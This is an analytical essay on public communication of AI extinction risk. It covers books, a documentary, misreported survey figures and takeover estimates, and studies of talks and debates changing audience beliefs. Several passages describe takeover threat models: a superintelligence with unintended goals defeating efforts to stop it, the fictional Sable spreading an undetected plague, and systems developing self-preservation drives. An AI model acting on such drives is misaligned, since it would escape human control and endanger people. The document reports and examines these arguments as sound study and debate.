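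Kraus makes nearly the same point without relying on the story. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that safety methods tested on weak systems will fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone, as a spacecraft tested only on Earth might fail near Mars. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between weak and strong systems. If there is no such break, engineers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. He also notes that the obstacles Sable overcomes read like a list of defences, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Nobody in the story suspects that an AI is behind the plague.

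Events since then have borne out Kraus's objection about public awareness. As he describes it, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while the rest of the world remains oblivious. AI did help to prove it in November 2026, but the public was already paying attention to AI by then. Sinha wrote that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public discussion in September. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, because they expect people to respond badly even to shocks they notice.

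In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. The book's plan includes a treaty among leading countries, inspections of anyone who gathers many advanced chips, and a ban on research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train. It also includes military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. They ask officials to say openly that they would join a treaty if others did, and everyone else to talk, protest and vote. Alexander thought their proposal followed from their premises, but wished they had spent less time on how to run the ban and more on how to get countries to agree to one.

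Publishers subtitled Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" in the United States and "The Case Against Superintelligent AI" in Britain. American readers would expect an explanation of how people would die, while British readers would expect a case they could weigh and reject, with more emphasis on policy than on prediction. The difference is fairly small, since the British publisher's description also calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb". It is not known which subtitle drew more readers, because the two markets differ in too many other ways.

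### The quarrel over bluntness

Yudkowsky and Soares first defend their book's title by saying they believe it. On the book's website, they write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They also argue that bluntness works. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they reject advice to campaign instead on job losses or data centres' water use, because audiences notice when somebody argues for one thing while worrying about another.

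Soares gives his evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). When friends of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he urged them to say plainly that AI threatened extinction. They did not, and the bill was vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the episode is consistent with both explanations.

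Soares's other evidence is the praise the book attracted before publication. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement saying he was sceptical that AI development was heading towards extinction. Soares was understandably surprised by this response, given the title, but he also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Such endorsements show that respectable people will publicly associate themselves with a blunt claim, which could embolden others, but they are poor evidence that the bluntness persuaded anybody.

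Alexander noticed that moderates and MIRI each think their own honest view is also the better publicity, which is awkward for both. Moderates say a cautious message preserves access to government and industry, while MIRI says the public is tired of cautious messages. At most one of them can be right about a given audience, although a senator and a bookshop customer may well respond to different messages.

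Many of the complaints about the book concern how it makes its case. In a New York Times piece quoted by Albergotti, Stephen Marche compared reading it to spending time with annoying students trying mushrooms. Marche also wrote that the authors failed to define their terms, and the AI researcher Steven Adler replied that they define superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. According to Mowshowitz, Shakeel Hashim agreed with the message but found the prose painful. Soares grants that a speaker who seems arrogant can cause a backlash, but he says that his advice to be brave is about content and that a person can say something alarming in a modest tone.

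Other critics want more proof. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers theory illustrated by parables, when a book with its title should be full of evidence. The three run a company that aims to automate human work and say critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Yet Kraus, who is neutral, also found no conclusive argument, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the case urgent but not well developed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the book's reasoning proves too much. He thought that training offers some evidence of what a mind will later want, and that people might go on rewarding and correcting AI systems for a long time.

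The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost certainly helped it get noticed. The publisher advertises it as an instant New York Times bestseller and says the New Yorker and the Guardian both named it among the best books of 2025. In July 2026 Mark Huntington reviewed it in *Family Medicine*, a journal for doctors.

### *The AI Doc* and the frightened father

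Daniel Roher frames the danger more gently in *The AI Doc*, which he narrates as a man about to become a father who wants to know whether this is a reasonable time to have a child. This turns an abstract danger into a family's problem. It also lets Roher ask beginner's questions without seeming foolish, and gives viewers who know nothing about AI someone to identify with.

Early on, he meets the people who fear the worst, and they terrify him. He then looks for hope and finds optimists who promise cures and abundance. By the end, he takes the apocalypse seriously but refuses to despair, a position he calls "apocaloptimist" in his subtitle. Professional keynotes often follow the same order.

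Telling the story through Roher's feelings may lead viewers to judge each expert by how that expert affects his mood. Tristan Harris's remark about friends who do not expect their children to reach high school is terrible for an expectant father to hear, but as evidence it is one man's report of what some unnamed people believe. A viewer would need to know who they are and why they think so. The optimists' promises need the same scrutiny, because hope after an hour of dread feels like an answer even when nobody has rebutted the fears.

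A common complaint is that Roher let large claims pass, especially from the company heads he interviewed. A director who needs such people on camera has a reason to be polite to them. Roher plays a layman, who cannot cross-examine the head of a laboratory on technical safety, but he and his co-director had months in the editing room to add what he did not know during the interviews. A film can also start a conversation without settling who is right, but viewers of this one learn only that they should care and take part, not which law or treaty to demand.

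### A moderate book and a sceptical one

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs AI at Microsoft, published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in 2023. He fears that AI and synthetic biology will become cheap enough for almost anyone to misuse, and that a state that watched everybody closely enough to prevent this would be a tyranny. He proposes "containment", ten measures ranging from technical safety research and audits to international alliances. He also describes the spread of these technologies as more or less unstoppable, a view that suits his professional interest in building AI.

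In *The AI Con*, by contrast, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that the problem is hype, including warnings of superintelligence, which make companies' products sound more powerful than they are. They blame firms and investors who want to replace or devalue human work. They urge readers to ask hard questions, refuse the products, mock the grand claims and support workers who resist. This gives ordinary people more to do than any of the other three works. But it also leaves readers poorly prepared if the systems turn out to be as capable as their makers say, and progress in 2026 has made that a serious weakness.

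| Work | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Training methods that nobody can steer, and a race among companies and countries | The race is suicidal | A long global ban, enforced by treaty |
| *The AI Doc* | Parents cannot tell what world their children will live in | A few companies building something they barely understand | The public deserves a say | Stay hopeful, pay attention and press for a safer course |
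| *The Coming Wave* | Powerful tools will spread to people who misuse them, and stopping them could require tyranny | Profit, national rivalry and falling costs | Looking away is irresponsible | Ten measures for containment |
| *The AI Con* | Hype hides harm to workers and the public | Companies and investors who profit from the hype | The sales pitch is dishonest and exploitative | Question, refuse, mock, organise and regulate |

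All four authors blame companies to some extent, but they disagree about what the companies are doing wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies may succeed in building what they promise, while Bender and Hanna think the promise itself is a swindle, so someone who takes in both books cannot simply combine their warnings.

### The "missing quadrant"

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed how they frame AI since 2024. Their *AI Snake Oil* project dealt with present and near-term effects, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they said they were turning to the medium-term future. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

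The three authors set out their position on a chart with two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Many heads of AI companies talk this way. The authors observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too, and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions against change. The authors say they take both seriously and think few others do.

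Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and an opponent replies that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and his colleagues accept the opponent's point, but ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They want many defences against AI's risks, of which aligning AI with human intentions is only one, and they call society's resilience the most neglected.

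This is also a frame, and it flatters its authors, since the chart makes everyone else seem to see only part of the picture. It also doesn't fit the fear of takeover well, since a hostile superintelligence might not need anyone to adopt it. Resilience would help against a wave of cyberattacks or a faulty agent in a bank, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's view it would not help much against an opponent that outthinks the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues do offer some evidence on the pace of events. They asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The three plan to repeat the test as models improve, so their confidence in bottlenecks is open to correction.

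Not all sceptics are satisfied with this calmer vocabulary either. In a talk to educators in November 2026, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters treated the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice too. People rarely organise to stop something normal, so a teacher who wants to keep AI out of the classroom may find the word harder to argue with than talk of doom.

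## How accurately do talks, books and headlines report expert opinion?

Speakers who want a general audience to take AI risk seriously often quote a number from experts, since few listeners can judge the technical arguments themselves. To fit the number on a slide or in a headline, speakers and headline writers have to shorten the survey question or forecast behind it, and they often cut the words that specify which disaster the experts meant, by when, and under what conditions. This happened to two widely repeated claims, one from a 2023 talk and the other from a November 2026 lecture.

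### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma." They told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. They asked people to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die.

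The number came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts put many of them to only a random subset of respondents. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of their 149 answers was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median of their 162 answers was 10%.

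Harris and Raskin's line matches the question about control. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, so their arithmetic was right. But they left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected people to survive under machine rule could have answered 10% while giving extinction almost no chance.

Harris and Raskin also left out the broader question, whose median answer was half as high, and so used the more alarming of two inconsistent answers. The answers are inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more probable than all the ways together. Mentioning control probably made the danger easier to picture.

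The 162 people who answered were a random sample that AI Impacts drew from the survey's respondents, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Some critics object that the sample is too small, but the low response rate matters more, since the people who ignored the survey may have had different opinions.

The plane comparison is more misleading than the statistic. Engineers know the plane they built, but many of the surveyed researchers, though they had published on machine learning, had never worked on anything like the systems that worried Harris and Raskin. A flight also ends within hours, while neither survey question specified a time frame.

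### Five per cent or sixteen?

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023 and invited about 20,000 researchers from six publication venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report answers from 2,778 of them. Of these, 1,321 answered the broadly worded question, which had no deadline and no mention of control. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%, and the mean is 16.3%. If the most worried researcher changes their answer from 80% to 10%, the mean falls to 9.3% and the median stays at 5%. The median describes a typical respondent, while a few very worried people can pull up the mean. A speaker could honestly quote either, but should say which it is.

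Grace and colleagues also found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "More than a third" is therefore accurate for every wording, while "half" is at the top of the range. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but speakers who warn of extinction seldom mention this.

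Comparing the two surveys suggests that the answers were rough impressions. According to AI Impacts, researchers in 2023 expected human-level performance one to five decades sooner than those in 2022 had, but the medians for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10%. If people had based their risk estimates on a detailed picture of the future, such a large change in the dates should have changed those estimates too.

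### The critics and Grace's reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of someone already worried about extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

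Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that other busy people had too, leaving junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had taken money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part so that enthusiasts wouldn't be the only ones to respond. About 15% of those invited responded, compared with 4% in a similar survey published in 2025. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they got to the questions about extinction. Grace also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the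 social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%.

That last check is strong evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because leaving out the most interested respondents does not add the sceptics who refused to answer. But there were probably too few of them to change the result much. Grace says that only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have said 0%, the new median would be at about the 41st percentile of the current answers, which is probably lower than 5% but unlikely to be zero.

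A more serious doubt is whether people mean the small percentages they give. In one earlier study, researchers showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one study with this result. Her reply is reasonable, but it would be better to test the "1 in X" question, with its examples, on AI researchers.

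Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, though some evidence suggests the share is low. She defends the survey because it disproves the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey is therefore good evidence that concern is common among researchers, but it does little to show that the risk is 5%.

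Newer surveys have not replaced the 5% figure. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon" a year later. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. But someone could want that because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, so the answer can't stand in for a probability of extinction. Speakers who quote the 5% in late 2026 are quoting opinions from October 2023, and they should give the year.

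### Paul Christiano's coin flip

After warning his Toronto audience of a takeover within three years, Paul Christiano gave more detail, which Wells quotes at length. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that even if humans survived, they would no longer decide their own future. He said that developing AI as quickly as possible, in the easiest way, would make a takeover within those three years "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development, but said it would be exceptionally high even then.

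Paul Christiano had already given estimates in September, in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He gave more in an interview published a week after the lecture, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
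| 9 November | Three years | Companies build AI as fast as they can | About a coin flip |
| 9 November | Three years | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high", with no number |
| 16 November | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |

The 15% and the coin flip can be consistent. Someone who sees a 50% risk at full speed and a 6% risk otherwise, and who puts the chance of full speed at one in five, arrives at an overall risk of about 15%. Christiano had probably also become more worried by November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited in the interview the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

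Many readers got a simpler message. Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Gibbs reported this sentence accurately, but her headline changed "most people in this room" to "you", and her story left out the coin flip and its condition. Wells quoted Christiano fully but still chose the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano's sentence doesn't imply this, because the most likely cause of death only has to be likelier than any other single cause. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so a person with a 30% chance of dying because of AI would fit Christiano's sentence but would still probably die of something else.

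A worse error began with an accurate Gizmodo article, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026). Dellinger reported the coin flip with its condition and included the September estimates. Further down, he quoted a social media post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from collateral damage, such as a major war or the release of bioweapons.

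Four days later, another technology site, Futurism, attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, cited Gizmodo's article and placed Shlegeris's sentence between two of Christiano's. He also cut the examples of collateral damage, and the headline mentioned only death and slavery. His opening line changed three years to "the next year or so" and omitted the condition about building as fast as possible, although he quoted that condition later in the article.

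The next day the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал repeated the story in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026), crediting Futurism. The site reported that an OpenAI board member had put the risk at 20%, but that figure was another man's estimate for a broader set of events. Wilkins probably just misread who was speaking, but anyone who had played the recording of the lecture could have caught the mistake.

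The "about 10%" in Constantin's headline sounds like a measurement, but Christiano's phrase, "more like 10% than 1%", gives only a rough size. Even his 4% estimate from September fits that phrase, since 10 is two and a half times as large as 4, while 4 is four times as large as 1. Readers who compared the 4% with the headline would conclude that his estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks, which may be true but doesn't follow from what he said.

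A headline can include the condition attached to an estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps", and the article explains that the one-year and three-year estimates cover different periods. The paraphrase of the condition is a little too mild, because a lab could take some proactive steps without building AI as fast as possible, but readers at least learned that the 50% depended on what companies do.

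Headline writers also name a different disaster from the one the expert described. In September Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and wrote that most people could die as a result. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes his phrase beneath a headline about extinction. Sceptics make similar mistakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly, then restates the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

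### Why the estimates run from near 0% to 99%

Expert estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%, according to Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The low estimate is from Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, and the high one is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

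Some of the gap comes from people answering different questions. Extinction is less likely than a takeover, and the period a forecast covers matters even more. A steady risk of 2% a year would add up to about 87% over a century, so one person could honestly give either number. Forecasters also differ over whether to assume that governments will step in.

Real disagreement remains after that, and small differences over each step multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires that somebody builds superintelligence, that it has goals its makers didn't intend, that it defeats attempts to stop it, and that most people die as a result. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 66%. Someone who gives them 50%, 20%, 20% and 50% ends up at 1%, which is about 66 times lower, even though they give every step at least a 20% chance.

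Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their views formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could switch off if it misbehaved, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. People who saw AI as a tool also knew less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

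He infers that teaching these concepts might narrow the gap. It might, but people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their doubts may explain their unfamiliarity with the concepts. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

A single expert can also give very different numbers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and saying in 2024 that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The second estimate, as quoted, has no deadline. Forecasters may also keep one estimate based on their own reasoning and another that allows for the views of colleagues who disagree, so a speaker can choose the quotation that suits the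 talk.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, would prefer that experts gave no numbers. He argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", the public hears an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the numbers sound more scientific than they are. But the alternative is a phrase like "high risk", which one listener may take to mean 5% and another 80%. Christiano's footnote is a good compromise, because he gives his numbers and explains that they are subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

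### What a speaker can fairly say in one sentence

"Experts put the risk anywhere from 0% to 99%" is true but gives an audience almost no information, because it describes only two people at the extremes. A fair sentence about researchers in general would be, "In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher saw about a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and more than a third said 10% or higher." This sentence gives the year, includes the alternative to extinction, and shows that many respondents were more worried than the typical one.

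A sentence about one person's opinion needs to include the person's name, the predicted event, the period and any condition, as in "Paul Christiano thinks that if companies build AI as fast as they can, there is roughly an even chance of it taking over within three years." Either sentence takes about ten seconds to say. Harris and Raskin could have corrected most of their line by saying "half of the researchers who answered" and adding "or permanently lose power" after "go extinct".

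## Does hearing a talk change what people believe?

Only one study appears to have asked an audience for its risk estimates immediately before and after a talk about existential risk from AI. Nate Soares gave the talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, six months after his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky came out. Greg Kestin, a physicist who is Harvard's associate director of science education, interviewed him on stage, and the two wrote up the results together. Because the same people answered the same questions both times, the survey can show that their answers changed, but it is much harder to tell from it why.

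### What the Harvard audience heard and answered

*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, covers an evening event at which Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Soares opened by describing mad scientists who breed very intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons. He said people should get concerned before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then showed news stories about AI systems doing just that. The rest of the talk followed the book's argument that nobody should build superintelligence.

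Soares and Kestin describe their conversation as two-sided, and Soares was challenged at times. When someone brought up research into how AI systems reach their conclusions, he replied that it was too slow to keep up. He also complained that many people misread his book's title as a prophecy of doom, even though it starts with "If".

About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match first and second surveys for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. People chose one of seven answers. They also used five-point scales to rate their confidence in that estimate and their agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

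| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean risk estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same risk estimate both times, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The less familiar people said they were with the subject, the more often they raised their estimates. Among those who reported little familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

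The word "unimpeded" matters as much here as the condition on Paul Christiano's 50/50 estimate, because someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think catastrophe is unlikely. The audience started at 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but some of that gap comes from the wording, since the researchers weren't asked to assume that nobody would intervene.

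Agreement on the global priority question started at 93%, so it had hardly any room to rise. It reached 96%, a difference of about two people. Kestin and Soares still found a statistically significant shift, so most of it probably came from people who already agreed and now agreed more strongly.

### Why the median rose 20 points and the mean about six

Most listeners gave the same answer before and after the talk, so the 20-point rise in the median doesn't mean that the typical listener became that much more worried. The median jumped because listeners could choose from only seven answers, and the median had to be one of them.

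With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. If 46 people answered 50% or lower before the talk and 43 answered 70% or higher, the median could be 50%. If two people then moved from 50% to 70%, only 44 would remain at 50% or lower. The median would rise by 20 points to 70%, while the mean would rise by less than half a point.

Far more than two people changed their views at Harvard, so the real effect was larger than in this example. The mean rose by 6.4 points, or about 570 points in total across 89 people, and 23 more people's scores rose than fell. If the rises and falls were similar in size, each person who changed did so by about 25 points, so the mean is also a poor description of any individual. About a third of the matched audience became much more worried, three-fifths did not change, and a few became less worried.

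### A likelihood ratio of about 3,700 to 1

Kestin and Soares summarise the strength of their evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. They calculate it using only the 35 people who changed, excluding the 54 who didn't.

One hypothesis is that movement had no direction, so that each person who changed was as likely to go down as up. The probability of any particular sequence of 35 rises and falls is then (1/2)³⁵, or about one in 34 billion. The other hypothesis is that people who changed had a 29 in 35 chance (83%) of going up. The probability of a sequence with 29 rises and 6 falls is then (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about one in 9 million. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the ratio:

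(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The observed split is therefore about 3,700 times as likely if changes went upward at that rate as it is if upward and downward changes were equally probable.

This calculation favors the upward hypothesis because the 83% rate comes from the data, and no other rate would have given so high a ratio. A stricter test would not fit the rate to the answers. If every rate from 0% to 100% counts as equally plausible beforehand, the ratio drops to about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence against chance as the explanation for what happened in the hall. A fair coin tossed 35 times would give a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 8,600 attempts.

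But the ratio compares only "mostly up" with "no direction". It would be the same if the arguments had persuaded 29 people, if 29 people had wanted to be kind to the speaker, or if all 29 had returned to their old opinions the next morning. With ten times as many people and the same split, the ratio would be enormous, but we still wouldn't know why people's answers changed or whether the change lasted.

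### What else could have moved the answers

The study had no control group of comparable people who answered both surveys without hearing Soares. This is a serious problem in most before-and-after surveys, because news or the passing of time may have changed people's answers. It is less serious here, since the event was scheduled to last an hour and little else can have happened to the audience between the surveys. The event as a whole very probably caused the change in their answers.

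It is unclear which part of the event caused the change. People heard arguments, but they also spent an hour thinking about a question that many had perhaps never tried to answer with a number. They sat among others who nodded or laughed, in a Harvard lecture hall that gave the speaker some authority. Comparing them with a control group that heard a different AI talk in the same room, without the part about extinction, could have helped separate some of these influences.

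Demand effects, in which respondents change their answers because they sense what the survey-giver hopes to hear, are harder to dismiss. The Harvard audience could easily guess the hoped-for answer, because the speaker had just spent most of an hour explaining why the number should be high, and the second survey was identical to the first. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. But the correlation was weak, at 0.29, and politeness could also produce it, since a person who wants to show that a talk has convinced them would report both a higher risk and more confidence.

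But people also like to look consistent, so anyone who remembered their first answer may have repeated it despite some private doubt. The 54 unchanged answers could therefore hide small changes in belief. The seven-answer format hides more of them, because a listener who went from 52% to 58% might have had no way to record the change. On balance, demand effects probably inflated the rise, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

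The sample was self-selected twice, because people chose whether to attend and then whether to answer. Harvard (2026) advertised the event under the book's full American title, including "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and told readers that the race to build superhuman AI had put them on the path to extinction. People who find that idea silly were unlikely to come, which explains why 93% of the sample already wanted the risk to be a global priority. Self-selection does not make the result wrong, but it limits the result to people who would come to hear this case, and they may be unusually open to it.

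About half of those who came are missing from the results. Some presumably left early or didn't fill in the second form, and bored listeners seem more likely to have done so than persuaded ones. In the worst case for Soares, if none of the roughly 90 missing people raised their estimate, the share of the whole audience that did would be 16%, not 33%.

Soares, who has a book to promote and a treaty to campaign for, is also a co-author of the study of his own talk, and Kestin was on stage with him. This is no reason to suspect the counts, but authors with a stake in the result can mislead readers without meaning to, for example by choosing which of several true numbers to put first, and this study leads with the median. Soares and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody knows whether the result would hold for other speakers, formats or audiences.

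The breakdown by familiarity is the most interesting result and also the most fragile. It fits the idea that new information persuaded people, since experts had already heard the arguments. It is also weak evidence against demand effects, which should have raised at least one or two experts' estimates. But newcomers may hold their opinions more loosely, or may have first answered 50% because they had no idea. People who started near the top of the scale also had less room to rise.

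These results are too weak to show that experts find Soares unconvincing, because the group included only ten self-described experts. Even if a quarter of all such people would raise their estimates after a talk like this, a group of ten would include none of them about once in every 18 tries. The two who lowered their estimates may have done so for idiosyncratic reasons.

### Votes at public debates

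Debate audiences provide the other direct evidence, which at first seems to point the opposite way. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued for it with Max Tegmark. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The audience was 67% for and 33% against before the debate, and 64% for and 36% against afterward, a three-point swing that gave LeCun and Mitchell the win (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

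The result is much less reliable than that record makes it look. Karl von Wendt (2023), who supports Bengio's side and admits to being heavily biased, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. An early version of the result put the final vote at 61% to 39%. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, and a small difference in response rates could have produced the swing. If 35% of those who favoured the motion and 40% of those who opposed it had answered the email, the vote would have gone from 67–33 to 64–36 without anyone changing their mind.

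Suppose instead that everyone did vote twice, and that each team persuaded 9% of the other team's supporters to switch sides. Bengio and Tegmark would lose 9% of 67, which is about six points, and gain 9% of 33, which is about three. They would finish with 64%, which matches the official result. Two equally persuasive teams could therefore have produced that result, because the team that starts with more supporters has more to lose.

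Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) posted a summary saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The same sum shows why this is wrong: 3 percentage points is the net change. In the example, 9% of the audience switched, but most of the switches cancelled out. The true figure could be far higher. Before the debate, 92% said they were prepared to change their minds, and nobody can work out from the published totals how many did.

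Popular positions tend to lose support in debates on many subjects. Robin Hanson, in *Why Refuse To Debate*, looked at 27 debates from one American series and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. He guessed that giving a view half of the time on stage makes it seem closer to equally plausible, and concluded that anyone whose side is ahead should refuse to debate. The economist Alex Tabarrok had explained in *Debating Economics* (2009) why this pattern is odd. If the teams are evenly matched, an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should on average leave split 30 to 70. A predictable drift towards the middle suggests that the votes reflect something besides the quality of the arguments.

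Later and larger collections of debates broadly support Hanson. An analysis of 119 debates from Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared US) found that initially popular positions tended to lose support, and that the pattern was strongest for science and technology. *Winning a Debate* covers 88 of the series' debates. In seven of them, the side supporting the motion began with at least 60% of the vote, and it lost six of the seven. Bengio and Tegmark began with 67%, so there was reason to expect them to lose before the debate started.

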